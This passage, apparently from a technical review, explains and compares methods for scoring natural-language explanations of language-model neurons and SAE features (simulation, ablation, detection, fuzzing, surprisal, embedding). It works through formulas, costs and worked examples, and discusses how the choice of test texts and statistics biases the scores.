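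OpenAI's ablation score requires exactly that. GPT-2 processes the same text three times: once normally, once with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones, and once with them replaced by the neuron's mean activation. At each position GPT-2 produces a probability for every possible next token, and the score compares how far the two replacements shift these probabilities:

ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(simulated, normal)] / E[AvgJSD(mean, normal)]

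JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no possible outcome in common. AvgJSD averages it over the positions in a text, and E averages over texts. If replacing activations with the mean gives an average divergence of 0.010 and replacing them with the simulated values gives 0.004, the score is 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that distorts the output as much as the constant mean scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

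If this formula measured squared errors in the activations instead of changes in GPT-2's output, an explanation's score after least-squares calibration would equal the square of its correlation. In the ten-token text, the right explanation's calibrated predictions are 7 and 7 for true values of 8 and 6, a total squared error of 2. Predicting the mean everywhere gives an error of 80.4. The score would therefore be 1 − 2/80.4 = 0.975, which is the square of the correlation, 0.987. Similarly, a correlation of 0.8 means that the calibrated simulation accounts for 64% of the variance in the neuron's activation on those texts.

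Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard but note that it takes a lot of computation. Correlation scoring only needs the true activations from the subject model, and one run of GPT-2 on a text records these for all 307,200 neurons. Ablation scoring needs further runs with altered activations, separately for each neuron and again for each new explanation. OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable proxy and used it for most of its results.

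The ablation and correlation scores can penalize the same error differently. If the simulator wrongly predicts a 10 at a token where the neuron's value barely affects GPT-2's next-word prediction, the ablation score hardly changes, but the correlation falls as much as it would for any other false positive. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) scores its explanations both ways, and fits two scaling parameters to match the simulated activations to the real ones before the ablation test.

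In a later experiment, *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) replaced the activations of a whole sparse layer with values that a language model had simulated from explanations of its neurons. This raised the subject model's loss about as much as setting the layer's entire output to zero would. Results were similar for SAE features. The likely reason is that most units in such a layer should be inactive at any token, so even occasional false positives add up when thousands of units are simulated together, an effect that scoring one unit at a time does not show.

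### What OpenAI found in GPT-2

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the total, with explanations that scored at least 0.8. According to GPT-4, these explanations accounted for most of the neurons' top-activating behaviour. Most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of all explanations scored poorly, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* recomputed the scores for 400 neurons from GPT-4's stored predictions and got a mean of 0.160.

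Scores fell in the later layers, and Lee and colleagues found most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the early ones. Larger subject models also had much lower scores, and OpenAI suggested that this might be because their later layers are harder to explain. One of OpenAI's baselines was a table of the neuron's average activation for each token. The table can describe a neuron that responds to one word wherever it occurs, but it predicts the same activation for "stop" in "don't stop" and "bus stop".

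A low average score does not show which part of the process failed. Scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, and even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Larger simulators did better, but still not as well as people. OpenAI got higher scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and then revise its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. Training models with a different activation function (the function each neuron applies to its weighted sum) also raised scores, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the neurons themselves.

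Lee and colleagues' repeat of the test shows how much the score depends on the set-up. They took neurons whose published scores were above 0.35, had GPT-4 write new explanations with OpenAI's original prompt, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as the simulator. The average score was 0.23. Some neurons chosen for their high scores will score lower on a second test whatever the simulator, so the weaker simulator probably accounts for only part of the drop. Yet when five of the researchers rated explanations of such neurons without knowing which prompt had produced them, those from GPT-4 with the original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5. The raters could see the neurons' activations while they judged. People may find an explanation satisfactory when they look at the texts it covers, even if a simulator predicts activations poorly from it on new texts.

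OpenAI also compared its scores with human judgements and found that people preferred the explanations that scored well. This is some evidence that the explainer and simulator aren't relying on a code that people can't understand. It doesn't show that the preferred explanations are correct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited a small group of top-scoring neurons and still found discouraging results.

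### Directions made to fit an explanation

If neurons score poorly because each one mixes several concepts, some other direction in the layer might score better. OpenAI tried to find such directions by optimising the score itself. A direction v assigns each token the activation v·x, where x is the list of the layer's activations at that token. The search starts from a random direction and alternates between two steps:

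1. GPT-4 explains the current direction and simulates its activations from the explanation.
2. With the simulated activations held fixed, the program adjusts v to increase their correlation with v·x.

The second step works because the correlation is a smooth function of v once the predictions are fixed, so the program can compute which small change to v would raise the correlation fastest. GPT-4 then explains the new direction, and the cycle repeats.

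In layer 10, these directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The directions' average was higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons. This was early evidence that individual neurons might be the wrong units to explain.

However, the comparison favours the directions. When the simulator's predictions are fixed, the direction with the highest correlation is the one that a linear regression would find for predicting them from the layer's activations. The search therefore fits the direction and the explanation to each other. A high score shows that the layer contains enough information to reconstruct what the explanation describes, but it does not show that GPT-2 uses the direction.

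### From neurons to SAE features

The simulation score needs only a function that assigns a number to each token, so it works unchanged for SAE features. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues adopted OpenAI's loop of explaining and simulating for their features in 2023. Later work still uses the score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* includes it as one of four scores for SAE features. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that uses several model agents to explain polysemantic neurons, defines its score as the correlation between predicted and true activations on unseen data.

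Because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, a few strong activations can determine most of an explanation's score. Suppose a feature fires five times in a long text, once at 10 and four times at 1. If an explanation identifies all five places and the simulator predicts 10 at each, the explanation scores about 0.61. An explanation that covers only the strongest firing scores about 0.98.

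The score can reward an explanation for being too narrow. The bias towards recall in the "stop" example comes from a bias towards the strongest activations, which favours broad explanations only when those activations are similar in size and the test contains few near misses. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge" could outscore one that also lists the other bridges and monuments, unless the longer explanation says that they activate the feature less and the simulator predicts lower activations for them.

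### Transluce's trained explainer and simulator

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce used the score to produce descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 458,752 neurons. These neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so each got two descriptions, one for each sign. For one neuron, the texts with the most positive activations mentioned the east coast or eastern mountains, and those with the most negative activations mentioned places in the Pacific Northwest.

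The explainer, at first OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, received texts with brackets around the activating tokens instead of a number beside every token. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that simpler layouts like this roughly halved the prompt's length and raised simulation scores when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but not when GPT-4 was. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues sampled many descriptions and kept the one with the highest simulation score. For one neuron in the last layer, the candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86.

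OpenAI's prompted simulator was too slow for so many candidates, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict an activation from 0 to 10 directly at each token. They trained a first version on randomly chosen candidate descriptions paired with true activations. They then used it to rank the candidates for another 2,000 neurons and trained a second version on the best ones. They wanted the final simulator to learn from mostly accurate descriptions, because a model trained on poor descriptions might learn to ignore them.

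Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini as the explainer, training it on the description with the best simulation score out of 50 for each of 2,000 neurons. They used it to generate 25 candidate descriptions for every neuron in the model under study. To test the final descriptions, they compared them with a human expert's on 100 neurons. The expert, one of the researchers, saw the same texts as the explainer and could revise each description after seeing its simulation score, but tried only about three per neuron. The researchers then scored the best descriptions from the expert and the explainer on new texts.

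| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons on which the automatic one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted with OpenAI's method | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

Changing the simulator lowered the scores of the same descriptions by more than 0.2, but changed the gap between the automatic and human descriptions by only about 0.02. The fine-tuned simulator had been trained on descriptions from a similar explainer and might have favoured that style, but the second simulator had no such training and still scored the automatic descriptions higher. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the absolute scores, although the comparison was unequal, with 25 automatic attempts against three human ones.

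For the same reason, 0.61 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's average of 0.151. The subject model, the texts, the simulator and the number of attempts all differ, and Transluce's test set has four top-activating excerpts for every random one. Transluce's average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the steady decline across layers that OpenAI saw in GPT-2 is not a general rule.

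Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn connections between descriptions and activations that a person would not recognise, and so give high scores to less readable descriptions. They also note that their test set provides little information about a neuron's weaker activations. People who used the descriptions to steer the model's behaviour needed to know about related contexts in which a neuron is not relevant, but five random excerpts contain few of these.

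The whole project cost about 4.6 cents per neuron. Descriptions cost $15,951 in fees. Even with the small fine-tuned model, simulation took 2,891 GPU hours and cost $5,174. A cheaper test is to predict only whether a text activates the feature, instead of predicting the activation at every token.

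## Scoring by sorting texts: detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding

In July 2024, EleutherAI published two tests of this cheaper kind, detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, later added surprisal and embedding. All four measure how well an explanation separates activating from non-activating items, and none asks the scorer to predict how strongly the feature fires. (A fifth, the intervention score, deals with a feature's effect on the model's output.)

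### An explanation as a classifier

Paulo and colleagues ignore strength because, they say, a feature's activation varies mainly in whether it fires at all. They argue that an on-off predictor could capture most of the variance by outputting the feature's average non-zero activation wherever it expects the feature to be active, and zero everywhere else. They compare the activations to zero-inflated data, such as daily rainfall in a dry place, where most values are zero and the rest follow a distribution of their own.

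The claim is easy to check. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of tokens, and its activations on those tokens have mean m and standard deviation s. A perfect on-off predictor then captures this share of the variance:

(1 − p)m² / [(1 − p)m² + s²]

When p is tiny, this is almost exactly m² / (m² + s²), which doesn't depend on how rare the feature is, only on how much its active values vary relative to their mean. The on-off predictor captures 80% of the variance if s is half of m, and 50% if s equals m. The earlier feature that fires once at 10 and four times at 1 has m = 2.8 and s = 3.6, which gives 38%. This is the square of 0.61, the simulation score that a complete explanation of that feature got. The argument therefore works well for features with fairly even activations, but less well for those with a few very strong ones.

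A yes-or-no answer also takes very little output, so the same budget covers many more test texts, including texts that activate the feature only weakly.

### Detection

In detection, the scorer judges whole texts. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets, each 32 tokens long. To choose the activating snippets, they sorted candidates by activation strength into ten equal groups and took ten from each. They chose the non-activating snippets at random.

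The scorer, usually Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives instructions, some worked examples, the explanation and five shuffled snippets. The snippets are not marked to show where the feature might fire. The scorer answers with a list of five ones and zeros, and the program repeats this with new batches until every snippet has an answer.

Short explanations can be ambiguous, even in the worked examples. One example uses the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", but its answer key marks a snippet about a tackle and a guard as activating and one about a defensive end as not activating. The scorer is also instructed to return 1 if a sentence is "correctly labeled", which makes sense only for fuzzing.

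In a run with ten snippets, the explanation is "stop after don't or won't", and this time the scorer makes mistakes.

| Batch | Snippet | Feature fires | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "please don't stop the music" | yes | 1 |
| 1 | "the rain won't stop until Monday" | yes | 1 |
| 1 | "the bus stop on Mill Lane" | no | 0 |
| 1 | "don't ever stop asking questions" | yes | 0 |
| 1 | "a recipe for lentil soup" | no | 0 |
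| 2 | "they won't stop calling me" | yes | 1 |
| 2 | "don't park by the stop sign" | no | 1 |
| 2 | "if you don't stop now" | yes | 1 |
| 2 | "shares fell again on Friday" | no | 0 |
| 2 | "we don't stop for lunch" | yes | 1 |

The scorer is right on five of the six activating snippets (0.83) and three of the four others (0.75), so its balanced accuracy is 0.79. Both mistakes come from the word "after", which the scorer treated as "directly after" in the first batch and "anywhere after" in the second. With 100 snippets of each kind, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests, balanced accuracy and plain accuracy are the same.

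Detection is less strict than simulation because the scorer doesn't have to find the token on which the feature fires. If a feature fires on commas in recipes, the explanation "recipes" could get a high detection score without mentioning commas. But a scorer that sees only 32 tokens can't recognise a feature that depends on something a hundred tokens earlier. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to handle such features badly, and left them for later work.

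### Fuzzing

Unlike detection, fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies which tokens a feature fires on. The name comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program faulty inputs to see whether it handles them. The scorer again receives the explanation and five snippets, but each snippet has some tokens enclosed in markers. In some snippets the feature fires on the marked tokens, and in others the wrong tokens are marked. The scorer must answer 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation, and the score is again the scorer's accuracy.

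The method of making the wrong items matters a great deal, and it has two versions. In the first, from July 2024, EleutherAI used only snippets in which the feature fired, taking seven from each tenth of the activation range. It marked five correctly, and in the other two it marked randomly chosen tokens on which the feature did not fire. The right and wrong items therefore differed only in which tokens were marked.

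In this version, the scorer, Llama 3 70B, agreed with the correct marks but failed to reject the wrong ones, even though these were on random tokens. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model. When the explainer had worked from a random sample of activating texts, fuzzing and detection scores did not correlate.

In the other version, the wrong items are non-activating texts with random tokens marked. EleutherAI's software now uses this version by default and keeps the original as an option called "active". The default is probably easier, because a scorer can reject a wrong item just by noticing that the text is unrelated to the explanation. It therefore partly tests the same thing as detection.

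Neither version helps much in detecting an explanation that is too broad. If "stop" is again one token in 10,000, and one token is marked at random in each of 100 non-activating snippets, the chance that any of the marks falls on a plain "stop" is about 1%. So the explanations "the word stop" and "stop after don't or won't" would nearly always get the same fuzzing score.

### Surprisal

Surprisal scoring measures the probability that the scorer assigns to each snippet, instead of asking it a question. The scorer is a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The prompt contains several descriptions, each followed by sentences that match it, and ends with the explanation and the snippet. A good explanation should make activating snippets more probable, which lowers their surprisal.

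Some texts are easy to predict whatever the description, so the program also runs each snippet x with a dummy explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". The value of the real explanation z for that snippet is the difference from the dummy z₀:

v(x) = log p(x given z) − log p(x given z₀)

The score is the AUROC of these values. With made-up numbers for five snippets:

| Snippet | Feature fires | log p with explanation | log p with dummy | Difference |
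|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | −60 | −66 | +6 |
| B | yes | −71 | −72 | +1 |
| C | no | −50 | −52 | +2 |
| D | no | −80 | −77 | −3 |
| E | no | −64 | −63 | −1 |

Pairing each activating snippet with each non-activating one gives six pairs. A ranks above all three non-activating snippets and B ranks above two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Without the dummy, the program would rank the snippets by the third column, and the activating snippet would rank higher in only three of the six pairs. The score would be 0.5, no better than chance, mainly because C is easy to predict with any description.

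The difference adds up the effects on all the tokens in a snippet. An explanation that names a topic can make many tokens a little more likely, while one that names a function word may affect only one token. I therefore expect surprisal to favour topics, and the correlations below fit that.

### Embedding

The embedding score treats the explanation as a search query. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program embeds every snippet, and then embeds the explanation after an instruction to retrieve sentences related to it. It measures the similarity between explanation e and snippet t by the cosine of the angle between their lists,

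cos(e, t) = e·t / (|e| |t|)

and the score is the AUROC of these similarities. No language model has to read the snippets and give an answer, so this is by far the fastest of the four tests. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion gave similar scores.

Randomly chosen explanations had a median score of 0.51 on detection, fuzzing and embedding, which is about chance. The real explanations, for features from a 131,000-feature SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had medians of 0.74 on detection, 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.67 on embedding. A quarter of the random explanations scored above about 0.57, so a score of 0.57 for a single feature is little evidence that its explanation is right.

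### What the scores cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 snippets each. The token counts in the table are for one feature, and the costs are in dollars.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | 588 | 5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | 676 | 6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | 3,600 | 31,500 |
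| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | 18,700 | 219,100 |

Embedding needs about 4,000 input tokens per feature and a much cheaper model, which brings it to about $50.

Most of the cost of detection comes from sending the same instructions and worked examples with every batch. A hundred snippets make twenty batches of five, each with about 850 input tokens, and the snippets account for only 160 of those. Some providers charge less for repeated text, but the table doesn't include that discount.

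On Llama 70B, detection costs about a sixth as much as all-at-once simulation. The real saving may be larger, because Claude was a better simulator than Llama 70B, while the two models gave similar detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanations. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing detection on Llama with simulation on Claude, which costs more than 50 times as much. That comparison is partly hypothetical, because all-at-once simulation requires Claude's token probabilities. Without them, a researcher would have to simulate token by token, which costs over 370 times as much as detection on Llama.

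### Where the scores agree

Tests that take less compute than simulation can usefully replace it only if they measure something similar. Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for the same 800 explanations, again for the Gemma SAE. The table shows the Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the explanations.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
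| Detection | 0.73 | | | |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | | |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing scores, which depend on picking the right token, correlate with each other. Embedding and surprisal scores, which depend on the text as a whole, correlate even more closely. Detection falls between these two groups and has the highest average correlation with the other scores. Paulo and colleagues describe surprisal as the score that correlates least with the others, but simulation has the lowest average when each score's four correlations in their table are averaged.

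Some of the disagreement with simulation comes from the simulator's errors. On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude as the simulator raised simulation's correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and with detection from 0.31 to 0.38. These gains are modest, so a better simulator probably wouldn't close the gap between the two groups of scores.

We can learn only a limited amount from the correlations because the 800 explanations are for different features. Some features are easy to describe, so their explanations will score well on any test. Two scoring methods can therefore give similar rankings across features but rank two explanations of the same feature differently.

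Another experiment by Paulo and colleagues suggests this. They explained the same features twice, once from only the most strongly activating texts and once from texts across the whole range of activation. The explanations from the whole range had higher median scores on fuzzing (0.77 against 0.73) and detection (0.74 against 0.72), but the explanations from the strongest texts scored higher on embedding (0.70 against 0.68). The differences are small compared with the spread between features, but anyone choosing between the two methods by embedding alone would have picked the one that scored lower on fuzzing and detection.

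### What a disagreement reveals

The most useful disagreement is a high fuzzing score with a low detection score. One Gemma feature scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The feature fires on words such as "is" in technical sentences, for example one about correct syntax. Its explanation, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", described the token but not this context. The scorer correctly accepted "is" when it was marked. Given whole snippets without markers, however, it rejected many that activated the feature and accepted others that merely contained a linking verb, such as a remark that preventing problems "is better in the long run".

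This diagnosis works because "is" is common. Many random non-activating snippets contain it, so an explanation that matches them all scores poorly on detection. With a rarer word such as "stop", an explanation that names only the token would score well on both tests, and the scores would not reveal the problem.

The reverse pattern, a high detection score with a low fuzzing score, suggests that an explanation has the right topic but the wrong token, as with "recipes" for the feature that fires on commas.

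In one of three other disagreements that Paulo and colleagues describe, a feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish marked links from other marked text, while the simulator had to identify which parts of each address activated the feature. The simulation score is low partly because the explanation leaves out a detail, and whether that detail matters depends on what the label is for.

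Another feature, which fires on "plus" and similar words, scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding. The simulator easily found "plus" in a sentence about potato bread and in another about Wonder Woman. The embedding model represents what a text is about, so it can miss a conjunction in a sentence about something else.

In the last case, by contrast, an explanation that mentioned "direction, movement, or progression" scored 0.74 on embedding but only 0.04 on simulation. The embedding score was high because most of the activating texts involved motion. But in one passage the simulator predicted activation on "waited" and missed the real activation in "to close down". A researcher who used only the embedding score would have kept this explanation, although it is nearly useless for predicting where the feature fires.

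Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible. They suggest embedding as a quick first pass to separate clearly bad explanations from promising ones, and detection and fuzzing to check whether an explanation has the right context and the right tokens.

### Delphi and the drift in definitions

EleutherAI maintains the code for these tests in a library called delphi. In the default run described in its documentation, delphi records activations on 10 million tokens, has Llama 3.1 70B explain the first 100 features of a layer, and scores the explanations by detection. Users can select fuzzing, detection and simulation as scorers in the settings file. Surprisal and embedding run from separate example scripts, so they are less likely to appear in other people's results.

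The names and statistics in delphi have changed over time. Some code samples in the documentation still call the detection scorer "RecallScorer", although detection also tests precision. Delphi's summary figures include F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the ten snippets above, precision and recall are both 5/6, so F1 is 0.83, while balanced accuracy is 0.79. The two measures differ more at the low end of the scale. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, a scorer that always answers "yes" has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.7 may be little better than always answering "yes".

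Neuronpedia stores fuzzing scores for many of its explanations under the name *eleuther_fuzz*. Each score is the balanced accuracy on 100 activating texts, ten from each of ten levels of activation strength, and 100 non-activating texts with random tokens marked. This is the default version of fuzzing, not the July 2024 version. The scorer samples its answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a second run can give a different score.

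In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne used delphi to compare explanations of 27 Gemma 2 2B features from three sources: delphi itself, a model-based agent that could test its hypotheses on new texts, and a group of interpretability researchers with Neuronpedia's tools. The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Source of explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
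|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 |

The researchers had tried to cover edge cases and weak activations, and their explanations did far worse than delphi's on detection and fuzzing, though not on embedding. For one feature, delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The researchers' explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%.

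That gap probably arose because the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, had trouble with the longer explanation's wording. Any text that contains "so far" fits both explanations, so a scorer that applied them correctly would find at least as many activating texts with the longer one. It would lose accuracy only if many of the non-activating texts contained "thus far" or "to date", which is unlikely. Parkhamchuk and Payne similarly think that qualifications make an explanation harder for the scorer to apply. With only 27 features, though, the size of the effect is uncertain.

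Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that a detection score is a poor measure of the feature alone because it also depends on the explainer and the prompt. Their intruder test uses no explanation. The scorer is given five texts with marked tokens, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

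The researchers also adapted the embedding score by replacing the explanation with activating texts and checking whether a new activating text is closer to these than to non-activating ones. Ordinary embedding models did poorly at this, perhaps because they don't handle the markers properly, so the researchers trained one for the task. They trained it only on features whose explanations scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so they still relied on the older scores that the method was meant to do without.

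Other projects use detection under different names or with different texts. SAEBench, a 2025 set of benchmarks for comparing SAEs, includes a detection test. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies a similar test to crosscoders, a relative of SAEs that rebuilds the activations of several layers at once. GPT-4o labels each example according to whether it fits the explanation, with a sensitivity (recall) of 0.88 and a specificity (the share of non-activating examples it rejects) of 0.92. Their average, 0.90, is a balanced accuracy. This isn't directly comparable with the much lower median of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues found for Gemma, because the subject model here is a tiny one that writes children's stories, and all the activating examples come from the top of each feature's range.

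## Choosing the test texts and the statistic

Explanations usually predict a feature's strong activations better than its weak ones, so a test that covers only the top of the feature's activation range, like the one in the crosscoder study, tends to give high scores. The choice of non-activating texts and the statistic that turns the scorer's answers into one number can each matter even more.

### Which activating texts

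Researchers choose activating texts twice, once for the explainer and once for the test. They can take the texts with the highest activations, draw at random from all the texts that activate the feature, or sort those texts by activation into ten equal groups (deciles) and draw the same number from each.

Random and decile sampling are similar, because a random sample also takes, on average, a tenth of its texts from each decile. Decile sampling mainly removes the chance variation in how many texts come from each decile. With only ten random texts, there is a 35% chance that none comes from the top decile.

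Testing only on the top texts makes a bigger difference. Suppose an explanation matches every text in the top four deciles, but none in the lower six and no non-activating texts. Its balanced accuracy is 1.0 if the test uses only the top decile, but 0.7 if it uses all ten.

Paulo and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern. Explanations written from the top texts were better at ruling out non-activating texts than those written from the whole range. But their accuracy on activating texts fell faster as the activations got weaker, which explains their lower fuzzing and detection scores. A test on only the strongest texts would have missed this drop in accuracy.

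One example is a feature that fires on "buffer". Given the top texts, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given texts from across the range, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

Sampling the whole range can also produce a worse explanation. Another feature fires most strongly on descriptions of food, often leftovers, and an explanation based on its top texts scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. With a random sample instead, the explainer wrote about tokens near prepositions and articles, and the scores fell to 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection.

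An explanation may not need to cover the weakest activations. EleutherAI suggests that these tend to be less related to the "true" feature, especially in smaller SAEs. If they are mostly noise, a decile test penalises an explanation for omitting what no short phrase could capture. Reporting accuracy for each decile, as Paulo and colleagues also do, at least shows where an explanation stops working.

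### Random and hard negatives

The "stop" feature shows how much the score depends on the choice of non-activating texts. Suppose the test again has ten activating texts, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and the scorer makes no mistakes. The table shows how balanced accuracy changes as more of the ten non-activating texts contain a plain "stop", as in "bus stop".

| Non-activating texts with a plain "stop" | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" | "stop after don't or won't" |
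|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The broad explanation ranks above the narrow one when the negatives are random texts without "stop", and below it when half of the negatives contain the word. So the choice of negatives can determine which of two faulty explanations a researcher keeps.

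A text about a bus stop is a hard negative because it resembles the activating texts but doesn't activate the feature. Random sampling seldom finds such texts. At the earlier rate of one plain "stop" in 10,000 tokens, 100 random snippets of 32 tokens have about a 73% chance of containing none. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives can't show whether a feature fires on a token everywhere or only in a particular context. They expect the problem to grow as SAEs get larger and their features get rarer and more specific.

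EleutherAI looked for hard negatives among texts that activate neighbouring features, meaning features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. The idea comes from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. For example, a general "stop" feature might split into one for "don't stop" and one for bus stops.

A text that activates the bus-stop feature but not the "don't stop" feature would be a good test of an explanation of the "don't stop" feature. "Don't stop at the bus stop" would activate both, so it is not a negative. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with features that fire together, and left these results to an appendix. Paulo and colleagues cite other work in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish between similar features. A high detection score against random negatives is therefore weak evidence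 that an explanation is narrow enough.

Neighbouring features only help if the SAE has a suitable neighbour. EleutherAI also proposed using embeddings of the explanation to find counterexamples. For the explanation "the word stop", such a search should return many texts with a plain "stop", and the feature's recorded activations would show which are negatives. But each explanation then gets its own test, so to compare two explanations of the same feature fairly, a researcher would have to pool their negatives and score both on the whole set.

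EleutherAI has also proposed editing activating texts, either by replacing the activating token with a synonym that does not activate the feature or by having a language model rewrite the surrounding words. The edited texts have to look natural, or the scorer may spot them without using the explanation.

### When the feature is rare

Hard negatives are useful for comparing explanations, but a test full of them doesn't show how well an explanation would work on ordinary text. A test with equal numbers of activating and random texts doesn't show this either, because most features rarely activate.

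Suppose a scorer using an explanation flags 90% of the texts that activate a feature (recall 0.90) and 5% of the texts that don't (a false-positive rate of 0.05). Its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925. If the feature activates on one text in 10,000, a million texts will include 100 that activate it, and the scorer will flag 90 of them. It will also flag 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 texts. Only 90 of the 50,085 flagged texts, or about one in 550, activate the feature.

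In general, if a share p of texts activates the feature, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

The other statistics respond to p in different ways:

| Statistic | Equal numbers of each kind | One activating text in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.002 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.004 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.04 |

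Whether this matters depends on what the label is for. Someone who looks up the label of an active feature mostly needs it to fit the texts on which the feature fires, so recall matters most. Someone who wants to use the label to predict when the feature will fire also needs precision on ordinary text.

A standard test is far too small to establish that precision. At a recall of 0.90, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.00009 for half of the flagged texts to be true cases. If the scorer correctly rejects all 100 non-activating texts in a test, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.00009 would require roughly 33,000 random non-activating texts with no errors.

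### Deleting and adding labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues checked which statistics can detect a bad explanation of a rare feature. They first wrote each score from 19 earlier studies as a function s(a, c), where a lists the unit's activations on the test inputs and c lists to what extent the explanation's concept is present in each input.

The methods differ in the function, the source of c (people, labelled data or a model), the type of input (a text, a token or part of an image) and the inputs included in the test. For OpenAI's simulation score, c is the list of simulated activations and s is the Pearson correlation. When crowdworkers judge whether an explanation fits a neuron's top images, they supply c only for inputs on which the neuron is active, so their score is a form of recall.

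Oikarinen and colleagues then took units with a known concept and corrupted the list c in two ways. The missing labels test changes a random half of the 1s to 0s, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are twice as many 1s, which imitates one that is too broad. A good statistic should fall in both tests. A statistic passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

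The tests covered eight groups of units from image and language models, and simulated units that matched their concepts exactly. One group came from the last layer of GPT-2 XL, where each unit predicts a particular token. The table shows the percentage of these units for which each statistic fell.

| Statistic | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 49.5 | 100.0 |
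| Accuracy | 1.9 | 16.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.6 | 9.5 |
| AUROC | 96.0 | 49.1 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 74.7 | 50.7 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| F1 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| AUPRC | 93.7 | 99.8 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the scorer's threshold changes. Across all groups, AUPRC, F1 and correlation over all inputs passed both tests. So did cosine similarity and intersection over union (the number of inputs that are both active and labelled, divided by the number that are either). Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC and top-and-random correlation failed the extra labels test, so they can favour explanations that are too broad. Precision failed the missing labels test. Accuracy and Spearman correlation failed both.

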